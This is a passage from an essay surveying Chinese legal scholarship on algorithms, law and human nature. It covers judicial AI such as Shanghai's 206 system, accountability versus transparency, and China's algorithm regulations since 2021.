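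This is better evidence for Yu than any failure by a machine would be, since the words were equally good and people still valued them less when they thought a machine had written them. The preference might fade as people get used to AI, and it is about receiving comfort rather than a verdict. Someone whose lawsuit depends on the answer may prefer an accurate program to a sympathetic judge. Zilly had a human judge, after all, and he wanted the judge to notice that he had changed.

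## How Chinese legal scholars received the essay

A search found no article that cites "Algorithmic Society and Human Nature" and no published count of its citations. Yu Chengfeng and Ma Changshan, who both wrote repeatedly on AI and law in those years, don't mention Yu Xingzhong in the notes to their 2018 articles or to two later ones, Yu Chengfeng's *人工智能时代的范式转移与法律变革* ("Paradigm Shift and Legal Change in the Age of AI", 2019) and Ma's *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度* ("The Reshaping Effects of Judicial AI and Their Limits", 2020). Ma's two articles have 190 notes in total. These four articles are a tiny part of a large literature, so someone else may well have cited the essay.

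Some of these omissions are more significant than others. Yu Chengfeng consulted a web page for his 2018 article in February of that year and may have finished writing before the essay came out. Ma was still consulting web pages in June. By 2019 and 2020, both men had had plenty of time to read the essay.

Similar wording isn't evidence of influence either. Shen and Zuo Yilu (左亦鲁, 2018) both take the term "algorithmic society" from Balkin, and Zuo's *算法与言论* ("Algorithms and Speech") opens by declaring that we live in one. Others were also discussing the other half of Yu's title, human nature. Ma ends his 2018 article by asking how people can keep their humanity in an age of algorithms, which is very nearly Yu's question. He then quotes Tim Cook of Apple, whom he calls "a scholar" in the text and identifies only in a note, as worrying less about computers thinking like people than about people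 thinking like computers, without compassion or values.

### Law as a refusal to learn

Yu Chengfeng builds on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who distinguished two ways of reacting when an expectation fails. Someone who finds a café closed on Monday learns not to come on Mondays. A seller whose customer doesn't pay still expects payment, and a court supports her. Law exists to keep expectations like the seller's stable, and it does this by not learning from breaches. Yu Chengfeng calls this "deep non-learning" (深度不学习), a play on the "deep learning" of AI.

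He traces the refusal back to ancient ways of ending disputes. In doubtful cases the legendary judge Gao Yao brought in a goat, which butted the guilty party. Diviners declared an omen lucky or unlucky. Both methods produced a decision without discovering anything. Ownership also saves people from endless discussion, because an owner can use her field without everyone else's agreement.

Yu Chengfeng describes a progression in how rules take effect. Traditional law makes people afraid to break it. Software in a car can make speeding impossible. A smart contract, a program that carries out a transaction as soon as certain conditions hold, removes the need for a court to enforce the deal. Machine learning keeps adjusting to new data, and he thinks law as we know it will "die" when the interval between noticing a problem and changing the rule shrinks to nothing. Some freedoms might disappear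 with it, since the law left many things alone partly because policing them was too expensive.

The weak step in Yu's argument is the inference that rules no longer bind if they change quickly. A city could recalculate its speed limit every minute from the weather and traffic, and still fine everyone who exceeded the limit in force. The argument works better for rules that change too fast for anyone to know them, because people then can't form expectations at all. Smart contracts also leave more for courts to do than Yu suggests. A program can release the money on delivery, but somebody has to decide what happens if the goods arrive broken.

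Yu Chengfeng and Yu Xingzhong disagree about the place of morality in law, even apart from algorithms. Yu Chengfeng's definition requires a court to disregard the parties' feelings and moral appeals and apply the text. By that standard, a program without moral feeling would have one of the qualities of a good court, and the Tang judge who sentenced a son to serve his mother at home was going beyond his role. Yu Chengfeng also counts religion and morality among the systems of norms that have already left public life, leaving only law. Yu Xingzhong wants morality and rationality to flourish together, so he would probably see the retreat of morality as part of the problem.

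In a 2019 article, Yu Chengfeng moved closer to Yu Xingzhong's position. He now wanted to protect human dignity and people of "flesh and blood" from the unlimited spread of technology. His remedies include press exposés, social movements, and checks inside technical systems modelled on eighteenth-century constitutions. But he also treats legal personality as a status that the legal system can assign to anything it needs to hold responsible, with or without a mind. If so, he needs to explain why a legislature couldn't reassign human dignity just as easily. A theory of human nature might explain this, and nothing else in the article does.

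### Rebuilding law around algorithms

Ma is much more confident that law can adapt. He argues that physical and online life have merged, that people now work alongside intelligent machines, and that rules from the industrial age fit this world badly. Platforms such as Taobao, the large Chinese online marketplace, write rules, punish those who break them and settle huge numbers of disputes, so the old opposition between state and citizen has become a three-way contest that includes platforms. He wants legislators to add justice in data, code and algorithms to the law's aims, and to put more legal rules directly into software.

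One of his own examples gives a strong reason to be wary of that last proposal. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system, and thousands of people were treated unjustly. The programmers lacked the background to understand the policies they were coding. Ma still calls the move towards coded rules unstoppable, but that prediction doesn't show that anyone should welcome it.

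He answers his closing question about humanity by proposing more laws on data use, algorithm audits, rights and liability. An audit might have caught the errors in Colorado, but it would do little to address Cook's worry about what happens to people's own habits of thought.

Ma's 2020 article on the courts comes closest to the reconstructed argument. Shanghai's "206 system" checks whether the evidence in a criminal case is complete and compares a judge's draft with decisions in similar cases. If the judge insists on an unusual result, the system sends the draft to the head of the division for discussion. Its sentencing model for theft was trained on 300,000 cases. Ma sees the appeal of such a system, because judges are human and their moods, energy and prejudices affect their decisions. But he later writes that justice can hardly leave out human nature (人性, not Yu's *bingxing*), because programs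 cannot respond to or care about another person.

Ma uses human nature to argue both for bringing in the machine and for keeping the judge. These positions are consistent, because the same judge can be capable of both prejudice and pity. But a court can't decide which tasks to hand over by appealing to human nature. The 206 system also shows how a court can keep a judge in charge and still discourage mercy, since a draft sentence like the Tang judge's would go to the division head.

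Ma mentions Liao Dan, whose wife had kidney failure. Liao forged a hospital's payment stamp and cheated the hospital out of more than 170,000 yuan over four years. In 2012 a Beijing court convicted him of fraud but suspended his three-year sentence. Ma doubts that anyone can compute the right answer in such a case, because justice involves conflicting values with no agreed ranking. This doubt was reasonable for systems that extracted standard features from case files, but it is a poor guide to present language models, which can set out both sides of Liao's case fluently.

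His argument about appeals has held up better. If all four levels of China's courts use the same program, an appeal will produce the same answer. If the higher courts use a better program, it is hard to see why the lower courts shouldn't have it too. A second human judge may be no wiser than the first, but she looks at the case independently, and a litigant loses that independent review however good the program is.

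### Accountability without transparency

Shen takes up the more practical question of what regulators should demand of the people who run algorithms. He thinks it is often impossible or harmful to make them publish their source code and data, as many writers wanted. An airport that explained how it picks passengers for extra searches would help a terrorist avoid one. He accepts publication for voting machines, because voters can't use knowledge of the code to cheat.

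Publication may also achieve very little. The Heartbleed security flaw remained for two years in software whose code anyone could read. The engineers who built AlphaGo were amateurs at Go and could not have explained each of its moves. A company can hide the important facts among thousands of irrelevant pages. And publishing a rule, even a perfect one, doesn't prove that an official followed it. A breath test can go wrong because the sensor is old or the police officer has taken a bribe.

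Shen therefore prefers accountability after the fact and gives transparency a supporting role. He cites the 2017 principles of the Association for Computing Machinery, an American professional body, one of which holds institutions responsible for an algorithm's decisions even when they can't explain how the algorithm made them. Yu Xingzhong tied accountability to transparency in his Singapore talk, and Shen gives good reasons to separate the two.

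Accountability after the fact depends on somebody noticing the harm. Everyone notices a plane crash, one of Shen's examples, but the applicant whom the hiring program ranked fifty-first probably thinks that other people were better qualified. Unless the employer has to keep records and let an outsider inspect them, nobody will bring her complaint.

Shen describes his approach as pragmatic and contrasts it with "essentialism", the search for what a thing really is. An essay on human nature looks like a clear case of essentialism. Zuo also leans towards pragmatism, but his subject shows why lawyers find it hard to avoid asking what is special about people. The company SearchKing sued Google after the company's ranking score fell from 7 to 4. In 2003 the court held that the score was Google's opinion, protected by the constitutional right to free speech. In 2014 a New York court similarly protected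 the Chinese search engine Baidu, comparing its choice of results to a newspaper's editing.

The American law professor Tim Wu objected that Frankenstein's monster could walk and talk but had no right to vote. One theory of free speech supports him. It holds that speech is valuable as part of self-realisation, which only a human being can have. Another holds that speech is valuable because competing opinions help people find the truth, wherever those opinions come from. Defenders of the companies avoid the issue by treating the program as a tool, like a pen, through which its makers speak. An account of human nature could help settle who holds the right to free speech, but it would also have to cover when a person is really acting through a machine, which Yu's remarks on empathy and morality don't.

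### The charge of false problems

Liu Yanhong, a criminal law scholar, attacked much of this literature as anti-intellectual (反智化) in the journal *Oriental Law* in 2019. In her view, writers were attaching the word "AI" to ordinary legal topics and inventing false problems, such as the criminal responsibility of robots, as if machines with human minds already existed.

The complaint about robots applies to Ma, who thought intelligent robots would inevitably become legal subjects. If the reconstruction is right, the complaint doesn't apply to the essay, because programs that rank job applicants already exist and don't need minds.

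The complaint about attaching "AI" to old topics is harder to answer. People made decisions without moral feeling long before computers. China's university entrance examination, through which Yu reached university in 1977, ranks millions of candidates by their marks, and an admissions office that applies a cut-off score doesn't consider why someone missed it by a point. This lack of feeling is also one of the examination's merits, because the rules that prevent examiners from showing mercy also prevent them from doing favours for friends. If an algorithm only does the same thing faster, Yu's problem is old and may not be a problem at all.

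Yu could reply that candidates know what the examination tests, while applicants don't know what the hiring program measures, but that objection is to secrecy and doesn't require a theory of human nature.

A better reply would address how much of life the scores cover. A society can tolerate one merciless contest if the people who lose it can still find an employer or a judge willing to make an exception. A Chinese legal essay published in translation by CSIS, a research institute in Washington, lists shopping, credit, performance management, sentencing and surveillance among the areas where algorithms now operate. Someone who scores badly in all of these might have nobody left to explain herself to. The CSIS essay recommends different rules for different types and degrees of harm, which is sensible for each type but could overlook the combined harm. Yu's theory of civil orders is about whole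 societies, so it at least has the right scope. He would still need evidence that the same people score badly in different fields.

### The rules since 2021

The legal scholars Ji Weidong and Sun Xiaoxia both published essays on human values and AI law in 2026. Their subject is close to Yu's, but that doesn't show that they drew on him. By then Chinese law had changed considerably.

The Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021, requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. If such a decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, she may demand an explanation and refuse to let a machine decide alone. This comes close to satisfying the reconstructed argument, because it brings a person back into the decision. But it might not help the applicant in fifty-first place. The company can say that its recruiter, who chose among the top fifty,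 made the decision, and she may never learn that a program ranked her.

Rules on recommendation algorithms followed in March 2022. Users can now switch off personalised recommendations, and providers may not design systems that lead people into addiction or overspending. Platforms that direct delivery riders and similar workers must improve how their algorithms assign orders and set pay and hours. These aims are humane, but they would only partly help the woman who takes photographs to suit a ranking program, because she can switch off the recommendations she receives but can't stop the program from ranking her pictures for other people.

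The same rules require providers to uphold "mainstream values". Services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people must also register their algorithms with the authorities. Officials thus have a large say in what counts as a good algorithm, and the standard isn't based on a shared human nature. Yu's older idea of state legalism describes this part of the rules better than his remarks on human nature do, because the government uses law to control companies and gains power in the process.

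In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI in the courts. Under the opinion, programs may assist judges but may not replace them, however far the technology advances, and the judge remains responsible for the decision. This position is sounder than the claim that machines will never have empathy or morality, because a rule about who should decide could still hold if machines came to decide better than judges.

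But it can't guarantee the quality Yu cares about. As Huang points out in his work on trust, law regulates outward conduct and can't regulate a purely inner state. A court can order a judge to read the whole file and write her own reasons, but not to care what happens to the defendant.
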